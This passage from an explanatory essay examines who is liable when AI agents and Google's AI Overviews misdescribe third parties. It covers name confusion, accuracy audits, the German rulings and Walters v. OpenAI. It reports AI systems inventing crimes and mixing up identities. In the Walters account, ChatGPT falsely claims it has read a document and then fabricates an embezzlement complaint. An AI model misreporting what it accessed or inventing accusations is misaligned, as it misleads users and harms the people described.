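# Who bears responsibility when an AI agent misrepresents a third party to its user

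## How an agent comes to misdescribe someone, and who could answer for it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that searches the web, compares what it finds, and may book, buy or send messages on a person's behalf. Much of the information it handles is about people and firms outside the conversation. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to pick a roofer from five local bids, and the agent rejects the cheapest, from Acme Roofing, because it finds a fraud lawsuit against a company of that name. The lawsuit is against a different Acme Roofing, two states away. The homeowner pays more than necessary, and the local Acme never learns why it lost the job.

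Five parties had a hand in that loss or might have prevented it. The provider makes and offers the AI system, as Google and OpenAI do. The deployer uses a provider's system in its own service; here that could be a home-repair website with a booking assistant. The user is the homeowner. The source is the web page, database or feed the agent took its information from. The described party is Acme, which never used the agent. Sometimes there are fewer than five parties. Google, for example, both builds and runs the summaries in its search engine, so there is no separate deployer to complain to.

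Something close to this happened to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, cancelled one of his concerts because of an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google places above its search results. According to his statement of claim, reported by CKOM, the summary described him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online. MacIsaac has said that the details came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation apologised and admitted that it had relied on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" (Stoddard 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*). MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million but ended the suit on 29 July 2026 (Powless 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*),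 so no court decided who was responsible for the mistake.

### From a search to a decision

The agent starts by turning the request into searches and fetching pages, as Google's AI Overviews do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works alongside the search engine's ranking system, writes a summary from the retrieved pages and attaches links to them. The purpose is grounding, which means tying each statement to a source that supports it. The pages used need not be the ones a person would have read. Of the domains cited in the paper's sample of overviews, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

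Next the agent has to decide which firm each page is about, and it got this wrong with Acme. Banks face the same problem when they check customers for bad press as part of anti-money-laundering (AML) compliance. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds and downloads articles, prepares their text, and uses a language model to judge whether each one concerns the person in question. The model relies on general knowledge from its training to make the match. That may work for a minister or a well-known banker, but a model's training data will contain very little about a roofer with nine employees.

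Language models have struggled to work out who or what a source describes. The test set *AmbigDocs* (2024) paired questions with documents about different entities that share a name, and the models often failed to give complete answers. *SearchAuditor* (2026), an audit of search agents, includes a case in which a model had to identify a person from a few biographical clues. The model found a hint in one search result, searched again, and concluded that the results "clearly point to" one man, based on a snippet it had not verified. A basic check for ambiguous names takes only one web search and one model call in *mimeo* (2026), a program that compiles an expert's public work. If the name is ambiguous, the program asks the user to choose, or stops.

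Summarizing comes after that, and it reduces several pages to a few sentences, so a qualifier such as "alleged" or "dismissed in 2022" is easily lost. The agent then ranks the firms against each other. Openly negative remarks are rare in AI answers. The search-marketing company BrightEdge, whose figures Fortune (2026) reported, found them in 2.3% of AI Overviews and 1.6% of ChatGPT responses about brands in three industries. But ChatGPT was the more negative of the two when shoppers asked for a decision between two products. AI answers seem to include more criticism when users ask for a choice rather than a description, and when five firms are bidding, one negative remark may be enough to rule a firm out.

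The last step is action, and agents do not reliably check before they act. In a simulated shop, *KC-Bench* (2026) required agents to notice when a customer's details conflicted with the shop's records and to ask about it before continuing. They often missed the conflict even when the name and email address plainly belonged to different people. The test concerned customers' identities, so it is only indirect evidence about third parties. Its recommendation to put identity checks in fixed code around the model, rather than rely on the model to make them, still applies.

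### Five errors and who could notice them

A damaging sentence about Acme can be false for five different reasons.

| Error | Example | Best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Acme lost its licence in 2024", which no page mentions | The provider |
| Mixed identity | "Acme faces a fraud suit", which names another Acme | The described party |
| Distortion of a true source | "A court fined Acme", when the linked article reports that Acme won | The provider, or a user who opens the link |
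| Outdated data | "Acme is bankrupt", years after it recovered | The described party, or a source that keeps its records current |
| Faithful repetition of a false source | "Acme uses banned materials", which a rival made up | The source |

The provider can catch inventions and distortions because it has both the finished sentence and the source pages, but it does not always do so. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes an overview that reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's own list of inductees, which includes him.

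When an agent confuses two similarly named parties, the error is harder to catch by comparing the sentence with its source, because the link works and the page does report a fraud suit against a company called Acme Roofing. The technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to arbitration, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The men's first names differ only in the order of two letters, but Jeffery Battle could see the mistake without any research.

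Old information can pass the same comparison. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were mostly reliable, but that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current. A source can reduce this error by dating and updating its pages.

An agent that reports its source accurately will still misdescribe someone if the source is false. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first in a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up, and a day later, as The Star reports, Google listed him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google's spokesperson called most such examples unrealistic searches. Chatbots do reject some falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by NPR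 and NewsGuard in which they mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results fared worse. But chatbots can find fact-checkers' articles about state propaganda, while hardly anyone publishes a rebuttal of a lie about a roofer. There are also many dubious pages for them to find. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 712 queries through four AI search engines, and a detection tool classed about 16% of the distinct sources they cited as AI-generated. It is unclear whether any person checked those pages, though they are not necessarily false.

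Acme would recognise most of these errors immediately, but it can't see the homeowner's screen. MacIsaac learned of his supposed convictions only because the concert's organisers confronted him with them. A complaint telling the provider that a particular statement is false, known as notice, therefore tends to arrive after the damage is done.

### How often the answers are wrong

Most of the available measurements count all errors, whether or not they concern a third party. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study with the BBC in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU (2025) reports at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy issues in 20%. According to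 the full report by the EBU and BBC, Gemini did worst, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its responses, against less than 25% for each of the other assistants. News publishers are also third parties here, because assistants sometimes attribute false claims to them that they never made. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37% in the later round.

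Those models are now more than a year old. The most careful audit from 2026 is by Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending queries on Google between 13 March and 21 April and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. It labelled 11.0% unsupported: the pages contradicted 2.7%, were inconsistent with one another on 1.4%, and did not address 7.0%. The contradicted claims amount to roughly one for every three overviews. Two people relabelled a sample of 100 verdicts, and the model's label matched their agreed one on 98.

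The 7.0% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers left out pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms, which could contain some of the missing support. Sports also made up half of the queries. More importantly, the audit measures whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. An overview that copied a rival's lie about Acme would pass, and one that took its facts from a page about the other Acme very likely would too. Citing more credible sites would not fix the unsupported claims, because a site's credibility had almost no correlation with whether the claims matched it.

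The AI company Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches drawn from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The Star reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, which made the answers harder to check. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. The second objection has merit, since The Decoder notes that SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Oumi's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour should also be lowered, because it appears to assume that every Google search produces an overview. Only 13.7% of the queries in the audit by Xu and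 colleagues did.

Earlier figures were much worse, though not strictly comparable. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an older evaluation in which only 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Tow Center at Columbia University found that eight AI search tools were wrong more than 60% of the time when asked to identify and cite news articles.

Only one of these counts applies directly to Acme. LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) covers descriptions of 250 companies in 20 industries by ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. The assistants got a company's core purpose right in 92% of responses, but they confused 5% of companies with another business and were four times more likely to materially misunderstand a local firm than a national brand. LLM Listed released these numbers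 to launch a service that monitors what AI systems tell people about companies, so it benefits from alarming results. Still, the gap between local and national firms is what one would expect if models fall back on general knowledge to distinguish companies with the same name.

### What the law offers each of the losers

Acme and the homeowner have both lost money, but they have different legal claims. Acme's is for defamation. Under US law, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide *Defamation*, a claimant must prove that the speaker made a false and defamatory statement about them, published it (communicated it to at least one other person), and was at fault. The statement must also have caused specific harm or be of a kind that needs no proof of harm. Truth is a complete defence, even if small details are wrong, and an opinion that implies no checkable fact is not defamatory.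 For example, "Acme looks risky" may not imply a checkable fact, whereas "Acme faces a fraud suit" states one.

In defamation law, a statement counts as published even if only one person reads it. But an agent that leaves out Acme without saying so and gives its user the other four names has arguably told nobody anything about Acme, even though the firm is just as badly off as if the agent had misdescribed it.

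In most US states, a private claimant such as Acme has to prove only negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. The Digital Media Law Project's *Proving Fault* explains that courts look at the publisher's actual state of mind at the time of publication, and that only a handful of claimants have met the standard in recent decades. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the test as whether the publisher knew or actually suspected that the statement was false.

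That question is hard to apply to a sentence that no employee saw before the user did. Negligence fits better because it depends on how well a statement was researched, sourced and verified, and a court could ask why a provider skipped a simple check on an ambiguous name. Notice of the error may matter for both grades of fault. Failing to correct an old statement does not generally prove actual malice. But an AI service may write a new answer to every query, so repeating the falsehood after Acme has complained looks more like making a new statement with knowledge that it is false.

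Trade libel is a related claim for false statements that damage a business's sales. FindLaw stresses that the falsehood must directly cause a financial loss, and that this link can be hard to prove. Stimmel Law adds that the statement must be one of fact. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, can at least point to customers who it says left after reading a false AI statement about it. Acme can point only to a job it did not get, and nobody told it why.

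Both of those claims protect the described party. Negligent misrepresentation protects the person who relied on the statement, in this case the homeowner. An opinion from the Tennessee Courts quotes the usual American rule that someone who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions can owe them the money they lose by justifiably relying on it. The model jury instruction in UNC School of Government's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2020) requires that the defendant supplied the information to the claimant, to a limited group that included the claimant, or to a client who would pass it on. An answer written for one user fits that description more easily than a newspaper article does. The claim is weakest on whether the reliance was justified. Google prints a warning under each overview that AI can make mistakes and that users should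 double-check, and a provider will argue that a user who ignored it is responsible for his own loss. Acme cannot bring this claim because it did not rely on the statement.

Users and sources can be defendants too. Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who prints an AI tool's false account of a football player, which the tool drew from the record of someone with the same name. The player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform. Student Press Law Center's *Four elements of libel law* (2001) warns that a publisher can be sued for reprinting someone else's libel. That rule often doesn't apply to intermediaries, which are services that pass on other people's statements. AI providers would therefore like their summaries to count as other people's statements. This argument failed in a Munich case in which AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, as reported in *Google pushes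 back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

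## The Munich judgment: an AI summary as Google's own statement

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I, a court of first instance, held that a false AI overview was Google's own statement and ordered the company to stop making it (LG München I, 2026). The order is an interim injunction, which German courts can grant quickly and on provisional evidence such as affidavits. It does not award the claimants compensation.

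The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints, which sells its titles through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, meaning a scam. On 20 January 2026 that search produced an overview, which the official text of LG München I reproduces in full. The overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices, particularly in connection with subscription traps, for which it named two other firms. It then listed the features of the "alleged scam": customers received further demands after they had paid, digital content stayed locked, nobody answered the phone, and the firm kept changing its name. The overview, which misspelled GeraMond, ended with advice such as not to pay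 unjustified demands.

On 26 January the same search brought up a second overview. One of those two firms has a name similar to the shop's, and this overview gave it as another name for the shop. It also described invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember. Both overviews linked to a law firm's warning about a different company, which did not mention either publisher.

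The publishers' lawyer complained on 2 February, by letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyer resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the overview had changed. New versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so Google's system was evidently able to distinguish between them.

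Google also refused to concede that the first two overviews had appeared. The publishers had emails with the overviews attached and a printout of the later results page, which the judges accepted as sufficient evidence. A roofer misrepresented in a homeowner's private session with an agent would have no such evidence.

### Why the judges attributed the text to Google

German law lets people and companies demand an end to an unlawful interference with their rights, whether or not the person responsible, called a *Störer* (interferer), was at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect one knowingly contributes to harm done by somebody else. A search engine that counts as an indirect interferer has to act only after a specific complaint, and only if the complaint reveals an infringement that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that it was an indirect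 interferer and that the publishers' complaint had shown no obvious infringement, since Google could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other firms.

For search engines, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, asks whether the operator merely makes other people's pages findable or adopts their content as its own. An operator adopts content when a reasonable average user, considering everything together, would think the operator takes responsibility for it. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that an operator has adopted content.

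The Munich judges treated the AI overview as Google's own statement for two reasons. First, the overview answered the query with a "Yes", summarized the results in its own words, sorted them under headings that none of the sources used, and told the reader what to do. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so Google had to answer for the result. Second, and most important according to the judges, the overview contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequently changing names.

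These two reasons would cover very different amounts of text. In the audit of Google's overviews by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages did not support 11% of claims. Google would keep its old protection for most of what its overviews contain if only unsupported claims count as its own, but would lose it for almost all of that text if rewording and rearranging are enough. Google prefers the narrow reading. According to So, a spokesperson told Reuters that the case "focuses on specific and narrow errors" and not on how overviews work in general.

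Google defended some of the accusations by pointing to customer reviews. The judges replied that Google had adopted even those claims, because it had used them to write sentences that did not appear word for word in any review. They came close to saying that paraphrasing a claim is enough to adopt it. They did not have to rest the whole case on that reasoning, though, because the most damaging claims had no source at all.

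Google relied on two older rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court had held that search engines have no duty to check pages before listing them. It reasoned that the internet is unusable without search, that a general duty to check would threaten the existence of search engines, and that an operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich judges thought none of this reasoning applied to overviews. In their view, the summary is a convenience, because users can find their way through the web with a list of links. Google can also check the summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it drew on.

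The answer about convenience may not last, because it depends on the ordinary results still appearing below the overview. As people hand whole tasks to agents and stop looking at lists of links, a provider could argue that agents have become as necessary as search was in 2018. The answer about comparing text with sources would still hold.

The other ruling, a 2013 Federal Court of Justice decision on autocomplete, was the more difficult precedent for the publishers. The court had held that autocomplete suggestions are Google's own content because Google's program forms the word combinations, but it required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation. So even if the overview was Google's own content, Google did not necessarily have to check it unprompted. The Munich judges distinguished the case on the ground that autocomplete suggests a question to the user, whereas the overview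 gives an answer.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges drew on press law in response. Because many people read only a newspaper's front page, a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if readers could have read the article inside. The judges considered an overview complete in the same way. They added that if everyone distrusted overviews and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

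Some evidence suggests that users don't check the overviews. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an overview appeared. The judges did not have to decide how much a prominent warning would help Google, because they found that the overviews before them gave no hint that they might be unreliable. Their reasoning suggests that a warning would not help much, since the possibility of disproving a statement does not excuse the person who made it. An American court gave such warnings far more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

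The last argument was that the publishers had no one else to sue. They could not usefully have sued the law firm, because its article was about another company. If Google were liable only in obvious cases, they would have had no remedy against a statement whose falsity takes some work to establish. This argument is strong where the AI invents something or confuses two firms, but weaker where an overview accurately repeats a lie, because the described party can then pursue the source.

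### Did the publishers have to complain first?

The judgment is less clear on whether Google is liable before anyone has complained. The judges called Google a direct interferer and denied it the notice-and-takedown privilege of search engines, which suggests that it is liable from the first false answer. But they also wrote that Google might have a duty to check only after a complaint. They didn't decide the question because the publishers had complained twice.

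The judges were firmer that once Google receives a complaint, it must compare the overview with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says this duty may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview is. It also interprets the judgment as imposing no general duty to monitor. If that interpretation is right, the decision does little for a firm like Acme Roofing, whose complaint would come too late.

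### EU law and the hosting exemption

Google could not rely on the exemptions in the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Articles 4 to 6 protect services that transmit, temporarily store or host information supplied by others. A host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it removes the content promptly after learning of it. The judges gave two reasons why this did not protect Google. First, Article 6(4) lets national courts order a host to end an infringement even when the exemption applies, so the exemption could not have blocked an injunction. Second, the exemption did not apply, because Google had made the statements itself and was not acting only as a host.

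The first answer was enough for the injunction. The second will matter more if the publishers claim damages, which Article 6(4) does not cover. They would then also have to prove fault under German law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to have personal data erased, but it protects only natural persons, meaning human beings. The publishers therefore had to rely on the German right of corporate personality, which protects a company's standing as a business. The parts of the EU's AI Act then in force added only a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, alongside whatever remedies national law allows. The judges did note that Google was the "provider" of the AI as defined in Article 3 of the Act.

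### What Google had to prove, and the two claims the publishers lost

The judges then assessed each accusation separately. They treated the sentence calling the shop known for dubious practices as an opinion, because it mixed fact and judgement inseparably. German constitutional law strongly protects opinions, even unreasonable ones, but this one lost that protection mainly because it rested on a false claim, the supposed connection with the other firms, which the publishers had rebutted with an affidavit. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because the opinion was the output of an algorithm rather than anybody's conviction, and because offering AI search is primarily a business activity.

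That second consideration would apply to any evaluation an AI system writes. If an agent called Acme "risky", its provider would probably have to show the Munich court some true fact that supported the word.

Most of the other accusations were statements of fact, and the burden of proof decided the outcome. German courts apply the criminal code's defamation provisions and require the speaker to prove factual claims that damage someone's reputation, which reverses the American rule. Google offered reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about unfulfilled subscriptions, unjustified reminders and poor service. The judges would not accept remarks by unknown users as proof, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. The reviews also did not mention people being tricked into subscriptions without knowing it.

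This part of the ruling matters well beyond cases of mistaken identity. AI shopping assistants routinely summarize customer reviews, most of which are impossible to verify. Taken literally, the Munich approach would require a provider to prove a claim such as "customers report that this shop does not answer the phone", or at least to make clear that it is only reporting what some customers wrote. The overview of 20 January instead stated the complaints as facts about the firm.

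The publishers lost on two points. According to the overview, a named debt collection agency would contact people who did not pay, and the publishers wanted to stop Google from claiming that they worked with that agency. The judges held that using a debt collector is not disreputable enough to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and their affidavit did not mention the claim.

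The publishers also lost on the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. The judges found that neither overview contained this statement. At most, readers might have inferred it, and a court can prohibit an implied statement only if it is factual and readers are bound to infer it. The judges seem to have overlooked the end of the 20 January overview. As reproduced in the judgment, it ends with a warning to be extremely careful when dealing with the shop, because this is a known scheme that "auf unseriöse Weise Abonnements verkauft" ("sells subscriptions in a dubious manner") and collects debts. That sentence arguably describes the scheme and not the publishers, but the judges did not make that argument. The mistake, if it is one, had little practical effect, since the injunction already covers the accusation of dubious business practices.

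The rule about implied statements could matter more to other claimants. If an agent drops Acme from its list of roofers without saying so, the homeowner may suspect that something is wrong with the firm, but that is hardly a factual conclusion the homeowner must draw.

Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court fees and Google 80%. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for every violation of the ban. Google had argued that a ban was unnecessary because the overview had already changed. The judges disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and nobody could be sure the algorithms would not produce the same claims again. They also refused to limit the ban to Germany.

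### Perfumes in Berlin, surgery in Frankfurt

Four days later, the Berlin Regional Court II took nearly the opposite view of what an AI summary is. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company sued over AI Overviews and AI Mode, the part of Google's search where users can ask an AI questions and follow up on its answers. When users asked for "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate a famous one, both features named the company's brands, listed the imitations and linked to their sellers. The company claimed trademark infringement and unfair competition, and lost on both claims.

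Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that Google used the brands in its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges thought an ordinary user would see these texts as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create content of its own. They also found that Google did not steer the texts' content, because it depended on what others had published and how well that matched the query. Advertisements for imitations above some of the overviews made no difference. The unfair competition claim failed because the two companies were not competitors. Google does not sell perfume, has no contract with the sellers it named and receives no payment for naming them.

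Lawyers disagree about whether the two courts contradict each other. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, argues that they do not necessarily do so, because the Berlin texts largely stayed within the linked results, whereas the Munich overview went beyond them and gave advice. Grünecker thinks the courts have markedly different ideas of what a search operator does, and prefers Berlin's. It warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could greatly expand liability and encourage providers to suppress too much.

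The outcomes are easy to reconcile. A magazine that prints a list of cheap imitations is clearly its author, but it is not using the famous brand to sell its own goods. The Berlin judges could therefore have dismissed the trademark claim even if they had regarded the texts as Google's own. Google's failure to act after a complaint was also an important part of the Munich case, whereas the perfume company had made clear that it was not accusing Google of such a failure.

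The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Both asked how a sensible user would understand an AI summary, and they gave opposite answers. The Berlin court said its answer would be the same even if the AI did not refer to its sources. The courts also disagreed about control. The Munich court said that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court said that Google had no decisive influence on the content. Both statements can be true, since Google decides how the system works without choosing each sentence. Google does seem able to check or withhold a particular answer, which is what matters to the party described. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that Google has cut back overviews on sensitive topics such as medicine and finance, sometimes to less than one percent.

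The Munich judges noted that Google had offered no support for its claim at the hearing that liability would make AI search impossible, which bears on Grünecker's worry about too much suppression. Grünecker also cites a recent European code of practice on AI-generated content, which focuses on transparency and risk management and does not treat providers as having written everything their models produce. The code is weak support for the Berlin view because it is not binding, and its general precautions do not settle who is liable to a firm harmed by one false sentence.

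In an earlier ruling, on 10 September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court expressly left open whether an AI overview was Google's own statement. A group of doctors had objected to an overview about penis enlargement surgery, which claimed that surgeons sever a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. The overview did not accuse the doctors of anything. They sued under competition law, arguing that Google was abusing its market power and that they were losing clicks. According to heise, the judges thought that objectively false information in an overview could unreasonably obstruct other businesses, but that this error was not serious enough in context. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* quotes them as finding the summary "ultimately not false" when read as a whole.

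Even so, the Frankfurt approach could help some businesses. A false statement about a type of product or treatment names nobody, so nobody in particular can sue for damage to their reputation. Competition law may give the affected businesses a claim, although the standard is high and the Frankfurt approach depended on Google's dominance in search.

### Google's appeal and the Aachen case

Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, which was not yet final when Connor reported on it on 12 June 2026 (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No decision on the appeal had become public by early December 2026. In Germany, disputes over interim injunctions end at the higher regional courts, so this case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice unless the parties also go through full proceedings.

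A different case may reach the Federal Court of Justice first. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an article on an Oxford law faculty blog, that on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno also cites an order of 23 September 2025 in which the Hamburg Regional Court applied personality rights to a false statement made up by Grok, a chatbot available on the social network X. That order came eight months before the Munich judgment, and a court in Kiel had dealt with an automated company register even earlier.

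German courts do seem to be moving in one direction when the complaint is that an AI system produced a false and damaging statement about a named person or firm. But Vetrugno overstates the agreement in describing these rulings as converging on the same answer under different statutes. The list includes Frankfurt, where the claimants lost and the judges did not decide whose statement it was, and it leaves out Berlin.

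The Aachen Regional Court joined them on 24 September 2026, in a case that closely resembles Ashley MacIsaac's. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital until the end of June. On 28 August a colleague alerted him to what Google's AI Mode produced for a search combining his name with *Freistellung*, the German word for release from duties. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the answer said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. He complained to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also achieved nothing. The court then banned three versions of the text.

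The Aachen judges adopted the Munich reasoning and extended it to AI Mode. They also relied on Google's refusal to act on an error it knew about, so this case, too, does not show whether a provider is liable before it receives a complaint.

The Aachen judges went further than the Munich judges on how Google could have checked. Comparing the text with its sources, as the Munich judges had in mind, can easily miss a mixed identity like this one. The Aachen judges said that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would then have concluded that the statements were false. The complaint adds a fact the source lacks, that these are two different people. The judges may have been too confident in this method, because language models often give way to an objection whether or not it is justified, and a professor who really had been convicted could raise the same one. In this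 case the judges had better evidence, because the doctor had sworn an affidavit and they themselves knew that the criminal case had been against another person.

The doctor got his injunction less than four weeks after he first heard of the problem. Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises people in the same position to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time, because the answers change from one query to the next. Pfitzer also advises them to tell the provider exactly what is wrong and what is true.

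Pfitzer also warns companies that offer their own chatbots or AI search that they need a working process to check complaints and delete false statements. It is uncertain how far the Munich reasoning applies to these companies. The judges held Google responsible because it offered the AI to users and because it alone could influence the algorithms. If a home-repair website runs its booking assistant on Google's model, the website offers the AI but Google controls the model. None of these rulings decides which of the two Acme should sue.

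## American libel suits over invented accusations: Walters, Starbuck and Keene

American libel claimants must prove fault as well as falsity, whereas the Munich publishers won their ban without having to show that Google was at fault. By June 2026 the law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine AI libel suits in American courts, the last two in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Mark Walters, Robby Starbuck and James Keene each sued over crimes that an AI system had made up or attributed to the wrong person. Only Walters's case has been decided on the evidence, and he lost.

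### What ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over investigations by his office. Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives one side's account of what happened, following the chat logs step by step and drawing on Riehl's testimony.

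Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new session and entered only the document's web address. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read the document. Riehl entered the address again and got a summary of a different lawsuit, which accused an unnamed treasurer of the foundation of embezzlement. When he asked again whether ChatGPT could read the document, it said yes and identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host with two nationally syndicated shows on gun rights, whom Riehl had known for more than ten years. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT supplied one. According to Walters, as reported in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, ChatGPT then produced the text of an entire complaint, with a wrong case number.

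Riehl had good reasons to doubt the accusation. He had read the foundation's press release about the real lawsuit, he knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and he had received "flat-out fictional" answers from ChatGPT before. He looked up the case number, which belonged to an unrelated case, and phoned the head of the foundation, who told him that the story was made up. This took about an hour and a half, according to the ABA Journal, and Riehl published nothing.

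According to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, however, Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. Riehl was Walters's friend and had the real complaint in front of him, yet he briefly wondered whether the accusation might be true. A homeowner who reads that Acme Roofing faces a fraud suit has less reason to doubt it, having never heard of the company and having no complaint to check.

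### Why OpenAI won

Walters sued on 5 June 2023. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case proceed but gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts leave nothing for a jury to decide. She ruled against Walters on the meaning of the text, on fault and on damages.

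The test for defamatory meaning was whether a reasonable reader would have taken the text to state actual facts about Walters, and Cason applied it to a reader in Riehl's position. *Defamation in the AI Era*, an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four facts that she emphasized: ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms of use mentioned inaccurate output, Riehl had the real complaint, and he quickly recognized the summary as fabricated. Cason also held that the text carried no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

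In most disputes over an AI agent in 2026, three of those facts would be missing and only the general warning in the terms of use would remain. An agent that searches the web opens the pages, or appears to, and its user normally has neither the original document nor any reason to suspect a mistake.

Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the claim also failed for lack of publication, because Riehl never passed the text on. However, the passages it quotes from the order concern the text's meaning rather than publication. Quinn Emanuel notes that delivering an answer to a single user may be enough for publication if the law treats the AI company as the speaker.

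Cason considered two standards of fault, negligence and actual malice. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her finding that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes make things up. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, which applies however much care the defendant took, and that no developer could then operate a language model. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Walters offered no expert of his own.

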